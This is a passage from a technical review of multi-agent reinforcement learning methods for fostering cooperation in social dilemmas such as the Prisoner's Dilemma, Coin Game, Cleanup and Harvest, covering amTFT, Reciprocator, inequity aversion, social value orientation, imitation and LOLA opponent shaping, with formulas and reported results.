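| **Player chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Choosing B together gives the largest total, 5. Choosing S together gives the worse-off player the most, 2. Using a shared coin toss to pick between B and S gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their average rewards. Each outcome has a reasonable principle behind it, and once both players have settled on B or S, neither can gain by switching alone. But if one agent maximises the total and the other protects the worse-off player, the first plays B and the second plays S in every round, and both earn nothing.

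Stastny and colleagues trained amTFT agents on different objectives and then paired agents that had not trained together. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, these pairs typically cooperated. In the game above, and in a version of the Coin Game where the best joint outcome benefits one player more, pairs with the same objective did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs with different objectives did much worse.

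In the unequal Coin Game, the players must work together to collect some coins, and each can collect others alone. Collecting only the joint coins gives the largest total but favours one player, so an agent that cares about equality expects the disadvantaged player to take some coins alone. An amTFT agent trained to maximise the total treats this as defection and punishes it. The punishment makes the outcome worse, even though both agents are trying to be fair by their own standards.

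Stastny and colleagues modified amTFT by giving each agent a set of acceptable objectives. The agent starts with one, and when its partner makes an unexpected move, it checks whether the move fits another objective in the set. If so, the agent picks again at random from the set instead of punishing. In the two-letter game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets shared no objective. Making even one agent flexible in this way also helped considerably in the unequal Coin Game.

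But a flexible agent, which accepts both objectives, ends up following its partner's if the partner accepts only one. In the game above, a player that prefers B gets 2 points instead of 4 if it gives way to a partner that insists on S. It would get nothing if it insisted on B, so the choice between insisting and giving way has the structure of Chicken. Each designer gains from building a stubborn agent if the other builds a flexible one, but both lose if both build stubborn agents.

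### Judging by one's own rewards

An agent cannot calculate a debit if it can't see what its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, proposed a simpler rule for such games. The agent has the same two kinds of policies as amTFT but decides between them by looking only at the reward it has received so far. It cooperates while its average reward per step is above

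$$T = (1-\beta)\,\rho_{CC} + \beta\,\rho_{CD},$$

and otherwise plays $\pi^D$. Here $\rho_{CC}$ is its long-run average reward when both players cooperate, $\rho_{CD}$ is its average when it cooperates with a defector, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient it is.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $\rho_{CC}$ is 3 and $\rho_{CD}$ is 0, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the threshold is 2.7. A permanent defector exploits the agent once. Mutual defection then earns the agent only 1 point per round, so its average stays below 2.7 and it never cooperates again. With amTFT, the defector would get repeated chances to exploit the agent.

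Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees. If the partner follows the cooperative policy, both players eventually earn the same average rewards as two cooperators. If the partner's behavior leaves the agent with a long-run average reward below $T$, the partner earns no more than it would from mutual defection.

To see why the guarantees hold, suppose bad luck has taken the agent's average below its threshold even though the partner is cooperating. The agent then defects, which earns it at least as much as cooperating would, so its average recovers and it returns to cooperation. If the partner instead keeps the average below the threshold, the agent eventually defects all the time. Since $\pi^D$ is an equilibrium, the partner can then do no better than the mutual-defection payoff.

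The second guarantee doesn't cover a partner that defects only occasionally. In the example, a partner that defects in slightly under a tenth of rounds keeps the agent's average just above 2.7, so the agent continues to cooperate. The partner then averages almost 3.2 points, more than the 3 it would get by cooperating every time. Lowering $\beta$ reduces this gain but makes the agent quicker to punish a partner for bad luck.

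Using the average of all past rewards also makes the agent slow to respond when its partner's behavior changes. After 90 rounds of mutual cooperation, a partner can defect ten times in a row before the agent responds. After 100 rounds of mutual defection, a partner must cooperate for 74 rounds while the agent defects to restore cooperation. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the partner can speed this up by giving the agent extra reward, which they call "giving flowers to apologize".

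Both guarantees apply only to games in which long-run average rewards don't depend on how the game started. If an early mistake could permanently empty a lake of fish, for instance, the agent might keep attributing the poor catch to its partner. The rule also offers no guarantee against a partner willing to lose reward to hurt the agent. Unlike amTFT, however, it does respond to such spite, because it tracks the agent's own reward.

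A real game is too short for long-run averages to be reliable, so the agent uses a threshold that changes over time. It simulates many games between two cooperators and many between a cooperator and a defector. For each point in the game, it takes a low percentile of the cooperators' total rewards so far and combines it with the average total of a cooperator facing a defector, using the same weights $1-\beta$ and $\beta$. The low percentile allows for bad luck, but it also makes the agent miss some defectors.

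Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the rule in a game called Fishery. Two players live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish appear on both sides and mature as they swim across. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so the players do best jointly if each leaves the young fish for the other. If one young fish appears on each side and both players wait, each gets 3 points. If neither waits, each gets 1. If only one waits, that player gets nothing and the other gets 4 points, from the young fish on its own side and the mature one that swims over. The game therefore has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

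The researchers trained 50 pairs of agents on selfish rewards and 50 pairs on summed rewards. They set the threshold slightly below the 10th percentile of the cooperators' totals, with $\beta = 0.05$. In 22 matches against cooperators and defectors, agents using the rule maintained cooperation with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them. These agents also earned high rewards with each other in 1,000-step games.

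The rule also worked in the Pong game, where it needed far less computation than amTFT because it didn't have to simulate the effects of each move. Peysakhovich and Lerer then made the game riskier. A player had always lost 2 points when its partner scored, but now it lost $2/p$ points with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. The expected loss was the same, so amTFT behaved as before. An agent that watches only its own reward may not notice for some time that its partner is playing to win. If $p$ is 0.1, it has a 35% chance of losing nothing over the first ten points that the partner scores. In short versions of this game, defectors could exploit such an agent but not amTFT.

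An agent that watches only rewards has less to observe during play, but it still needs extensive training beforehand. Its designer needs access to the game, or a good simulation of it, and must know both players' rewards to train the cooperative policy. The designer must still decide in advance what counts as cooperation.

### Returning a partner's influence

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduces Reciprocator, an agent that has no ready-made cooperative policy. It learns at the same time as its partner and gets an additional reward for returning good or bad treatment. To calculate that reward, it estimates how one player's move changes the other's prospects.

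The partner's influence on the Reciprocator is

$$I_{p \to r} = Q_r(s, a_r, a_p) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_p}\left[Q_r(s, a_r, a)\right],$$

where $a_r$ and $a_p$ are the moves of the Reciprocator and its partner, $Q_r$ is the Reciprocator's expected total reward, and $\pi_p$ is the partner's usual policy. A positive value means that the Reciprocator can expect more than it would if the partner had behaved as usual. The Reciprocator's influence on its partner, $I_{r \to p}$, has the same form with the roles swapped.

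The Reciprocator keeps a balance of what each player has done for the other,

$$B_t = B_{t-1} + I_{p \to r} - I_{r \to p},$$

and at each step receives the additional reward $B_{t-1} \cdot I_{r \to p}$, multiplied by a fixed weight. If the partner has done more for the Reciprocator than it received in return, the balance is positive, and the Reciprocator earns more by helping. If the balance is negative, it earns more by doing harm. The balance thus acts like the prosocial weight $\alpha$ from the previous section, except that it varies with the partner's conduct and can be negative.

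Suppose both players cooperate half the time in the conventional Prisoner's Dilemma, and only the current round's payoffs count. If the Reciprocator cooperates and the partner defects, the Reciprocator gets 0 instead of the 1.5 it could expect, so the partner's influence is −1.5. The partner gets 5 instead of 3, so the Reciprocator's influence is +2. The balance starts at zero and falls to −3.5.

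If the partner cooperates in the next round, the Reciprocator earns an additional reward of 5.25 for defecting and loses 5.25 for cooperating. If the Reciprocator defects, the influences are now +2 and −1.5, and the balance returns to exactly zero. Like tit-for-tat, the Reciprocator has no further reason to retaliate once it has exploited the partner in return. Mutual defection would leave the balance at −3.5, because each player would harm the other equally.

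The Reciprocator must observe the full state of the game, both players' moves, and both players' rewards. It doesn't need to know how the partner learns or inspect the partner's policy. It estimates normal behavior from several past episodes and updates the estimates only periodically. Otherwise a partner could lower the Reciprocator's expectations by behaving badly briefly, then receive credit for ordinary cooperation.

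Zhou and colleagues first compared several kinds of learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation is worth −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Two naive learners scored −1.98 each. When a Reciprocator played a naive learner, they scored −1.03 and −1.06, so the naive learner had learned to cooperate almost always. Two Reciprocators scored −1.06 each.

The comparison also included Model-Free Opponent Shaping (MFOS), which learns how to steer a learning partner by practising over many complete training runs. MFOS scored −0.65 against a naive learner, which scored −1.88. It had a much smaller advantage against a Reciprocator, scoring −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06. The agents in this comparison could calculate the long-run effects of their policies exactly, so the results don't show how well they learn from ordinary experience.

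When the agents had to learn from sampled games, a Reciprocator still taught a naive learner to cooperate, but the Reciprocator's own cooperation rose and fell in cycles. As the partner cooperated more reliably, the Reciprocator came to expect it, so the partner's influence fell towards zero. The additional reward then faded, and the Reciprocator behaved more and more like a naive learner and started to exploit its partner. The partner responded by defecting more often, which made its moves less predictable, restored the additional reward and brought the Reciprocator back to cooperation.

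In the Coin Game, a naive learner that trained with a Reciprocator came to pick mainly coins of its own colour, and both players earned a positive reward. The learner still collected about as many coins as it could, so it had changed which coins it preferred rather than how fast it collected them. MFOS kept the naive learner from learning much by reaching the coins first. Two Reciprocators learned to leave each other's coins alone and earned about 8 points each per 32 steps. Zhou and colleagues compare this with about 2 points for a version of LOLA, an earlier method for steering a learning partner, but they took that figure from the original publication instead of running the method themselves.

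Zhou and colleagues did not run a full tournament in the Coin Game, partly because training MFOS against Reciprocators takes a lot of computation, so these results don't show how well a Reciprocator resists exploitation there. (This report discusses a later tournament where it covers extortion.) They also cite a finding that the positions on the board often reveal what the players have just done. An agent can therefore sometimes respond to what its partner just did without remembering it, which makes the game a weaker test of memory than it appears.

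A designer who uses a Reciprocator doesn't have to specify a cooperative policy, but does have to choose a weight for the additional reward. Zhou and colleagues set it by hand, at 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 in the Coin Game. They acknowledge that a poor choice can give the wrong balance between influencing the partner and earning immediate reward. The agent cannot correct the weight itself, because it maximises its reward within each episode and doesn't account for how its conduct will change the partner's behaviour in later episodes.

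## Groups of more than two: fairness preferences and learned imitation

The agents in the previous section each had one partner, so when an agent stopped cooperating, the loss fell on the partner that had defected. In a larger group, the loss also falls on members that have cooperated all along.

In a three-player public goods game, each player can put 1 point into a pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each point contributed returns two-thirds of a point to every player, so contributing leaves a player a third of a point worse off and each of the others two-thirds better off. If all three contribute, each gains 1 point per round. If one stops, it gains 1.33 and the other two gain 0.33 each. If one of those two then retaliates by keeping its own point, the defector gets two-thirds of a point less, but so does the remaining contributor, who now loses a third of a point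 per round. That player sees that the other two contributed nothing, and if it retaliates as well, cooperation ends.

*When Punishment Pays* (Roberts, 2013) gives this as the reason reciprocity works in pairs but breaks down in larger groups. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2021) adds that one player among many has very little control over the others.

Players can get round the problem by fining the defector directly. In typical experiments with people, a player can give up 1 point to take 3 points from another. Roberts calculates that in the three-player game above, each point spent on fines earns the punisher 6 points if the defector responds by contributing more and enough rounds remain. But the third player gets the same benefit without spending any points, so if one fine is enough, each player would prefer someone else to impose it. Groups can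 also refuse to play with a defector or warn others about it, but the agents in this section cannot choose their partners.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Most of this work uses two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in the form that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) describe in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In both, five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps and get 1 point for each apple they collect. Each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself. It can fire a beam at another agent, and if the beam hits, the target is fined 50 points and the shooter loses 1.

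In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard, and they grow more slowly as waste builds up in a separate river. The game starts with slightly too much waste for any apples to grow, so an agent has to leave the orchard and clean the river before anyone can earn a point. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent does better in the short term by waiting in the orchard while others clean.

In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. An empty spot with three or more apples nearby has a 5% chance of regrowing one at each step, so regrowth takes 20 steps on average. The average is 50 steps with two apples nearby and 200 with one. With none, the spot stays empty for the rest of the game. A group that leaves a few apples in every cluster can keep harvesting, but each agent gains immediately by taking the last ones.

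Cleanup requires agents to give up some of their own reward to do shared work, while Harvest requires them to limit how much they take. In both games, agents can't easily tell who caused a shortage. An agent in Cleanup's orchard may not see the river, and a bare patch in Harvest looks the same no matter who emptied it.

To check that these games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues trained some agents that were forced to cooperate and others that were forced to defect. They made cooperators in Harvest by stopping agents from taking apples in sparse areas, and defectors in Cleanup by removing the ability to clean. They then plotted what one agent earns by cooperating and by defecting, for each number of cooperators among the other four. This plot, called a Schelling diagram, replaces the two-by-two table, which becomes unwieldy with more players. Both games met the conditions for a dilemma,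 and naive learners failed to reach good outcomes in either.

### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues gave their agents a dislike of unequal rewards, using a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. In a group of $N$ players, agent $i$ has the utility

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{w_{\text{envy}}}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{w_{\text{guilt}}}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

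The first sum measures how far others are ahead of the agent, and the second measures how far they are behind. Hughes and colleagues compare the two penalties to envy and guilt.

In the conventional Prisoner's Dilemma, the equally weighted prosocial agent from the two-player case cooperates with everyone, but an agent with a guilt weight of 0.5 cooperates only if it thinks its partner is likely enough to do the same. It values defecting on a cooperator at $5 - 0.5 \cdot 5 = 2.5$, so it prefers mutual cooperation, worth 3. Guilt doesn't make it cooperate with a defector, because it would then be behind, so it still prefers mutual defection, worth 1, to being exploited, worth 0. These preferences turn the dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which the agent cooperates if it thinks its partner is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. Adding an envy weight of 0.5 makes being exploited worse and raises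 that threshold to 87.5%.

In a game like Harvest, players collect apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards step by step would be meaningless. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards,

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly old rewards fade. Each agent can see everyone's smoothed reward at every step. The best results came with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of only 0.05. That guilt weight seems negligible, but smoothing applies the penalty again and again. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.95, for example, one apple adds a total of 20 to the smoothed reward over time. An agent that takes an apple while the others get nothing then pays $0.05 \cdot 20 = 1$ point of guilt, which cancels the apple.

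Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a high total. Guilt gives a clear signal here because agents can reduce it fastest by cleaning, which lets others collect more apples. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, because who is ahead at any moment depends largely on where the apples happen to be.

Envy had the opposite pattern. It didn't help in Cleanup, where fining an agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive. But in Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to make harvesting sustainable. With an envy weight of 5, each point by which another agent is ahead lowers the envious agent's reward by 1.25 points at every step. Imposing a fine takes away only 1 point and eliminates almost any lead, so the envious agent learns to fine agents that collect too fast, and they learn to slow down.

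The fines kept the peace, but Hughes and colleagues report that the groups lost huge amounts of reward to them. Each fine destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples.

Both preferences seem to work by making defection have consequences sooner. Learners have trouble connecting overharvesting to the damage it causes because the damage appears much later, whereas inequality between agents appears at once. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup or the envy penalty in Harvest, the benefit disappeared.

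A guilty agent does badly when the other agents feel no guilt. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because guilt led to cooperation in Cleanup only when most or all of the group had it. This may be because, under the formula, a guilty agent feels guilt, and so has a reason to clean, only while it is ahead. When it cleans, the selfish agents collect the apples and overtake it. After that, no agent has a reason to clean, and the river still gets too little cleaning.

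An envious agent does not need other agents like it in the same way. However, it alone gives up reward to issue the fines, while all five agents share the apples that grow back. Its preference can also be purely destructive. In a small test game, two agents sat in separate rooms, and the one with fewer apples could press a button that removed the other's apples. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples.

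### Social value orientation

Psychologists use "social value orientation" to describe how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a preference with one adjustable number. They describe the distribution of rewards from agent $i$'s point of view as an angle,

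$$\theta_i = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right),$$

where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents. If the agent and the others earn equal amounts, the angle is 45°. If the others average three times as much, it is about 72°, and if only the others earn anything, it is 90°. Each agent has a target angle and loses utility in proportion to how far it misses:

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta_i^{\text{target}} - \theta_i\right|.$$

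McKee and colleagues call agents with a target angle of 0° individualistic, 45° prosocial and 90° altruistic. These labels can mislead, because the angle depends only on the ratio between the agent's reward and the others' rewards. An agent with a 90° target meets it whenever it earns nothing and the others earn anything at all. It gains no further utility when the others earn more, unlike an agent that adds its partner's reward to its own.

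The researchers trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and on HarvestPatch, a variant of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies once agents take its last apple. They drew five agents at random for each game. In some populations all the agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average, with standard deviations between about 6° and 11°. The table shows the group's average total reward, with an equality score in brackets that is 1 when everyone earns the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

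| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Groups in which every agent had a target of 90° earned a lot in HarvestPatch but divided it very unequally. These agents' preferences can't all be met at once. In a pair, for example, the two angles always add up to 90°, so if one agent reaches its target, the other has an angle of 0°. In the larger groups, most agents did the work and a few specialised in collecting the reward, against their own preference.

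McKee and colleagues conclude that mixed populations do better than uniform ones, because the median agent in them earned 76% more in HarvestPatch and more than three times as much in Cleanup. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the most successful mixed populations had an average target of 75°, while the uniform ones had targets of 0°, 45° or 90°. At an average of 45°, where both kinds exist, the totals differ little (764 against 666 in HarvestPatch, with a standard deviation of 236 among the mixed populations, and 6 against 1 in Cleanup). Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with slightly higher median rewards in HarvestPatch when the average was high, but no such effect was clear in Cleanup. The table is therefore better evidence for a high average target below 90° than for diversity itself.

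The researchers also examined individual agents' behavior in one mixed population per game. Agents with higher targets cleaned more waste and more often left the orchard to clean while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, they more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from others, which prevented several agents from emptying one patch together.

Agents with higher targets also ended up with a smaller share of the rewards. For each extra degree in an agent's target, the angle it experienced rose by about 1.5° in HarvestPatch and 2.1° in Cleanup, so the rewards favoured the others more. This matches the agents' preferences, but a designer who cares about one agent's own reward would count it as a loss. These conditions were mild because the targets averaged 75° with a standard deviation of 7.5°. Almost all the agents had targets above 60°, so the most generous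 ones were never in a group with truly selfish partners.

A preference of this kind also doesn't make an agent reciprocal. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested whether meeting partners with varied preferences would teach reciprocity to a selfish learner. They used a simpler utility,

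$$r_i\cos\theta + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta,$$

which is the two-player prosocial utility on a different scale, with the group's average in place of the partner's reward. They trained agents with various angles, froze their policies, and then trained a new selfish agent against them.

In two-player games resembling the Stag Hunt and Chicken, the new agent learned to adapt to its partner. In the one resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma, it settled on a single policy for all partners and did poorly against unfamiliar ones. The test partners included tit-for-tat and players that stop cooperating after one or two defections. A likely reason is that in the Stag Hunt and Chicken, the best move depends on the partner even in a single round, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response to every partner that doesn't retaliate, and partners with varied preferences don't necessarily retaliate.

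### Imitating a partner's niceness

*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) extends reciprocity to larger groups by dividing the agents into an innovator and imitators. The innovator maximises its own reward. The imitators also collect reward, but they lose some if they treat others better or worse than the innovator does.

If the innovator's behaviour so far has a niceness of $N_{\text{inn}}$ and the imitator's has a niceness of $N_{\text{im}}$, the imitator gets the additional reward

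$$r_{\text{int}} = -(N_{\text{im}} - N_{\text{inn}})^2,$$

which Eccles and colleagues rescale to keep its size in a fixed proportion to the game's own rewards.

Imitation could make a selfish agent contribute. Suppose five players equally split a pool that is double their total contributions. A lone contributor gets back only 0.4 points for each point it puts in, so it shouldn't contribute. But if the other four imitate it and match its contribution, it gets back 2 points for each point.

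In one version of the method, the researchers define niceness by hand for each game. An agent scores higher in the Coin Game if it has committed fewer recent thefts, and higher in Cleanup if it has removed more waste. In Harvest, the score depends on how many apples surrounded each apple the agent took.

In the other version, the imitator learns what counts as nice. It trains a network to predict its own future reward in two ways, once from the innovator's situation alone and once from the situation and the innovator's move together. The difference is the niceness of that move,

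$$n(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

This is close to the "influence" that Reciprocator measures, but the imitator doesn't need access to other agents' rewards. The imitator adds up the niceness of past moves and reduces each move's weight by 5% per step, so a move counts half as much after about 14 steps. This short memory lets the imitator respond quickly and forgive.

The imitator judges its own conduct by applying the same network to its moves, as if it were the innovator. This works only if both have the same actions and rewards. In the Coin Game, Eccles and colleagues had to swap the colours in the innovator's view to make the two positions equivalent. The network's estimates are also unreliable for moves that the innovator rarely makes, so the imitator receives a further penalty for making them.

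With either version, groups that included imitators did better than selfish groups in all three games. *The Imitation Game* (2019), a shorter account of the same work, reports that all the agents benefited, including the imitators. In Cleanup, the innovator periodically went to the river and several imitators followed. In Harvest, groups with learned niceness first became efficient at stripping the apples, as selfish agents do, and later recovered as the imitators learned to recognise sustainable harvesting. Imitators with a hand-made measure recovered sooner and harvested more sustainably. Selfish agents collected their apples, on average, a tenth of the way through the game, whereas with perfectly even harvesting the average would be halfway.

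In the Coin Game, both versions increased the players' total reward and the share of coins that went to their owners. Neither matched the nearly perfect cooperation of amTFT, the agent that switches between a cooperative and a defecting policy. The numbers are not directly comparable, however, because Eccles and colleagues built their own version of the game. They attribute the gap to clarity, one of the four properties Axelrod praised in tit-for-tat. An agent that switches outright from cooperation to defection gives a learner a much clearer signal than one that becomes slightly less nice.

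Since the agents learned together, a group might have done well without any reciprocity. Eccles and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that the imitators did respond to the innovator. For one, they trained a separate network to predict the agents' moves in Cleanup and used it to measure how much each agent affected the others. With hand-made niceness, the innovator's influence on the imitators was 0.97, compared with about 0.3 for other pairs. With learned niceness, it was only 0.35, compared with about 0.2 for other pairs and 0.27 for two selfish agents. This evidence is therefore fairly weak for learned niceness, the version that matters more.

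The other tests are more convincing. When the researchers removed the reward for matching niceness and left only the penalty for unusual moves, groups in Cleanup did no better than selfish ones, so copying the innovator's habits over many games was not enough. They also took an innovator that had learned to clean while playing with four imitators and let several copies of it continue learning together. The copies soon cleaned less and the group's reward fell, so the innovator had been cleaning because of how the imitators responded.

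In the Coin Game, the learned network gave the innovator's thefts an average niceness of −0.35 and all the innovator's other moves a value near zero. It also rated steps towards the imitator's coin lower than steps away from it. So the imitator had learned which moves hurt it without being given a definition of theft.

The main five-player experiments had only one innovator, which avoids the difficulty described at the start of this section. When imitators stop cleaning, they are responding to the only agent that sets the standard, so there is no independent cooperator to punish by mistake. With two innovators, one cooperative and one selfish, an imitator could match either one or something in between, and its response would affect both. No test paired a trained imitator with a partner that always defects, so the results don't show how much the imitator would lose before it adapted.

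### When the players' incentives differ

Inequity aversion and a target angle of 45° both treat a difference in reward as a sign that a player has behaved badly. This is reasonable when all the players have the same opportunities, but *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can fail when their opportunities differ.

They give the example of two prisoners, the second of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If the first cooperates and the second defects, the first gets three years and the second gets five. Because the defector's sentence is longer, an agent that compares raw outcomes would feel guilty towards the partner that betrayed it.

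Demir and colleagues built unequal versions of the Coin Game and of ten-agent Harvest. In one version of Harvest, half the agents got 0.5 points per apple and half got 1.5. If a low-reward agent and a high-reward agent collect apples at the same rate, the low-reward agent's angle is about 72° and the high-reward agent's is 18°. Both miss a target of 45° by 27°, although they behave identically. To make their rewards equal, the low-reward agent would have to collect three times as many apples as the other.

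The trained agents found worse ways of dealing with the reward gap. In Harvest, low-reward agents with inequity aversion fell behind, received large envy penalties and eventually stopped moving, which left the apples to the others. Low-reward agents with a target angle of 45° attacked high-reward agents that had done nothing wrong, because they preferred equal rewards and attacking narrowed the gap. In this version of Harvest, a hit removes an agent for 25 steps but produces no apples. Low-reward and high-reward agents fired about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game.

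Demir and colleagues make three changes. The main one is to rescale each agent's smoothed reward before comparing it with others':

$$\tilde e_i^t = \frac{e_i^t - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values that the agent has had so far. An agent now compares how well everyone is doing by their own standards. In the prison example, the betrayed cooperator scores 0 and the defector scores 1. Rescaling also deals with the earlier problem of rewards in different units.

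The second change gives each agent its own weight on the social part of its utility, so agents whose actions affect others more can have a stronger social preference. The designer has to choose these weights by hand. With the third change, agents no longer need to see everyone's reward at every step. They exchange their rescaled rewards when they are in view of each other and pass on the most recent values they have for the other agents.

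With these changes, agents in the unequal Coin Game learned to collect only their own coins, and did so faster than with the original preferences. In the unequal Harvest, the targeted attacks disappeared and both kinds of agent collected apples over a longer period. The changes also helped when agents differed in abilities instead of rewards, such as when half the agents in Harvest had a wider beam.

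The rescaling can hide unfairness because it uses the range of rewards an agent has received rather than the range it could have received. Suppose one agent has always taken most of the apples, so its smoothed reward has ranged from 0 to 20 while its victim's has ranged from 0 to 2. When both are at their highest, both score 1, and the comparison shows no unfairness. Agents must also report their rewards to each other honestly, since one that understated its own would appear to deserve more. Demir and colleagues gave every agent in a group the same kind of preference, so their experiments could not have exposed either weakness.

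## Steering a partner that is learning: opponent shaping from LOLA to Advantage Alignment

Inequity aversion, imitation rewards and Reciprocator's balance all give an agent an extra reason to respond to how others behave. Even an agent that cares only about its own reward has a reason to do so if its partner is learning. If the agent cooperates more often after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects, the partner learns that cooperating brings more reward, and the agent benefits later. A naive learner misses this benefit. Opponent shaping means choosing behaviour to steer what a learning partner learns.

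### LOLA: a gradient through the partner's learning step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, turned this idea into a learning rule, LOLA. A naive learner with policy parameters $\theta_1$ follows the slope of its expected reward $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, where $\theta_2$ are its partner's parameters. A LOLA agent instead maximises the reward it expects after its partner has taken one naive learning step:

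$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

Here $\eta$ is the partner's learning rate. The agent doesn't choose the step $\Delta\theta_2$, but it influences that step, because the slope the partner follows depends on $\theta_1$. If the step is small, it changes the agent's expected reward by about

$$\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1 \cdot \Delta\theta_2.$$

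Foerster and colleagues add this change to the agent's present expected reward and differentiate the sum with respect to $\theta_1$. From the added part, they keep only the effect that runs through the partner's step. With $\delta$ as the agent's own learning rate, the update is

$$\delta\, \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 \;+\; \delta\eta\, \left(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2.$$

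The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second multiplies the agent's gain from a change in its partner's parameters by how much the agent can alter the direction of that change.

A small example shows how this leads to reciprocity. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability $q_C$ after its partner cooperated and $q_D$ after its partner defected, while the partner cooperates with a single probability $y$ whatever happened before. All these probabilities start at one half, as does the agent's chance of cooperating in the first round. With the conventional payoffs and $\gamma = 0.9$, the ordinary slope is −0.675 in both $q_C$ and $q_D$, so a naive learner lowers them together. The agent's reward rises by 3.5 for each unit of $y$. Each unit of $q_C$ adds 2.7 to the slope that the partner follows, because cooperation now earns the partner more, and each unit of $q_D$ takes away 3.6. The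 LOLA agent's slopes are therefore

$$q_C:\ -0.675 + 9.45\,\eta, \qquad\qquad q_D:\ -0.675 - 12.6\,\eta.$$

Once $\eta$ exceeds about 0.07, the agent learns to cooperate more after cooperation and less after defection, which is the direction of tit-for-tat.

In a single round with no memory, LOLA's shaping term pushes the agent further towards defection. The partner's slope is then $-(1+x)$, where $x$ is the agent's own cooperation rate, so a more cooperative agent gives its partner a stronger reason to defect. LOLA optimizes only the agent's own payoff, and it produces cooperation only where the agent's policy can respond to what the partner does.

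### What LOLA earned

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a discount factor of 0.96. They trained 50 pairs of naive learners and 50 pairs of LOLA agents, all using policies that remember one round. The naive pairs averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost permanent mutual defection. The LOLA pairs averaged −1.06, and 81% of their play fitted tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues report 21% for the naive learners, but this can't be the share of pairs that cooperated, since that would have raised the average to about −1.8. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17 and naive pairs still averaged −1.98.

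They also paired the two kinds of learner with each other. In the table, the learner in the row comes first.

| | Naive partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

LOLA earns more than naive learning against either partner, so a selfish designer choosing between the two would pick LOLA, and two such designers would both do well. A second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its partner uses LOLA, did worse against a LOLA agent than LOLA itself did, earning −1.17 rather than −1.04. Foerster and colleagues found this encouraging but warned that a search less limited than gradient steps might still find a way to exploit LOLA.

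In the Coin Game, two naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. These LOLA agents could read their partner's network parameters, which no agent could do with a stranger. When each agent had to infer a model of its partner from the partner's moves, the share fell to about 60%.

### Repairing LOLA

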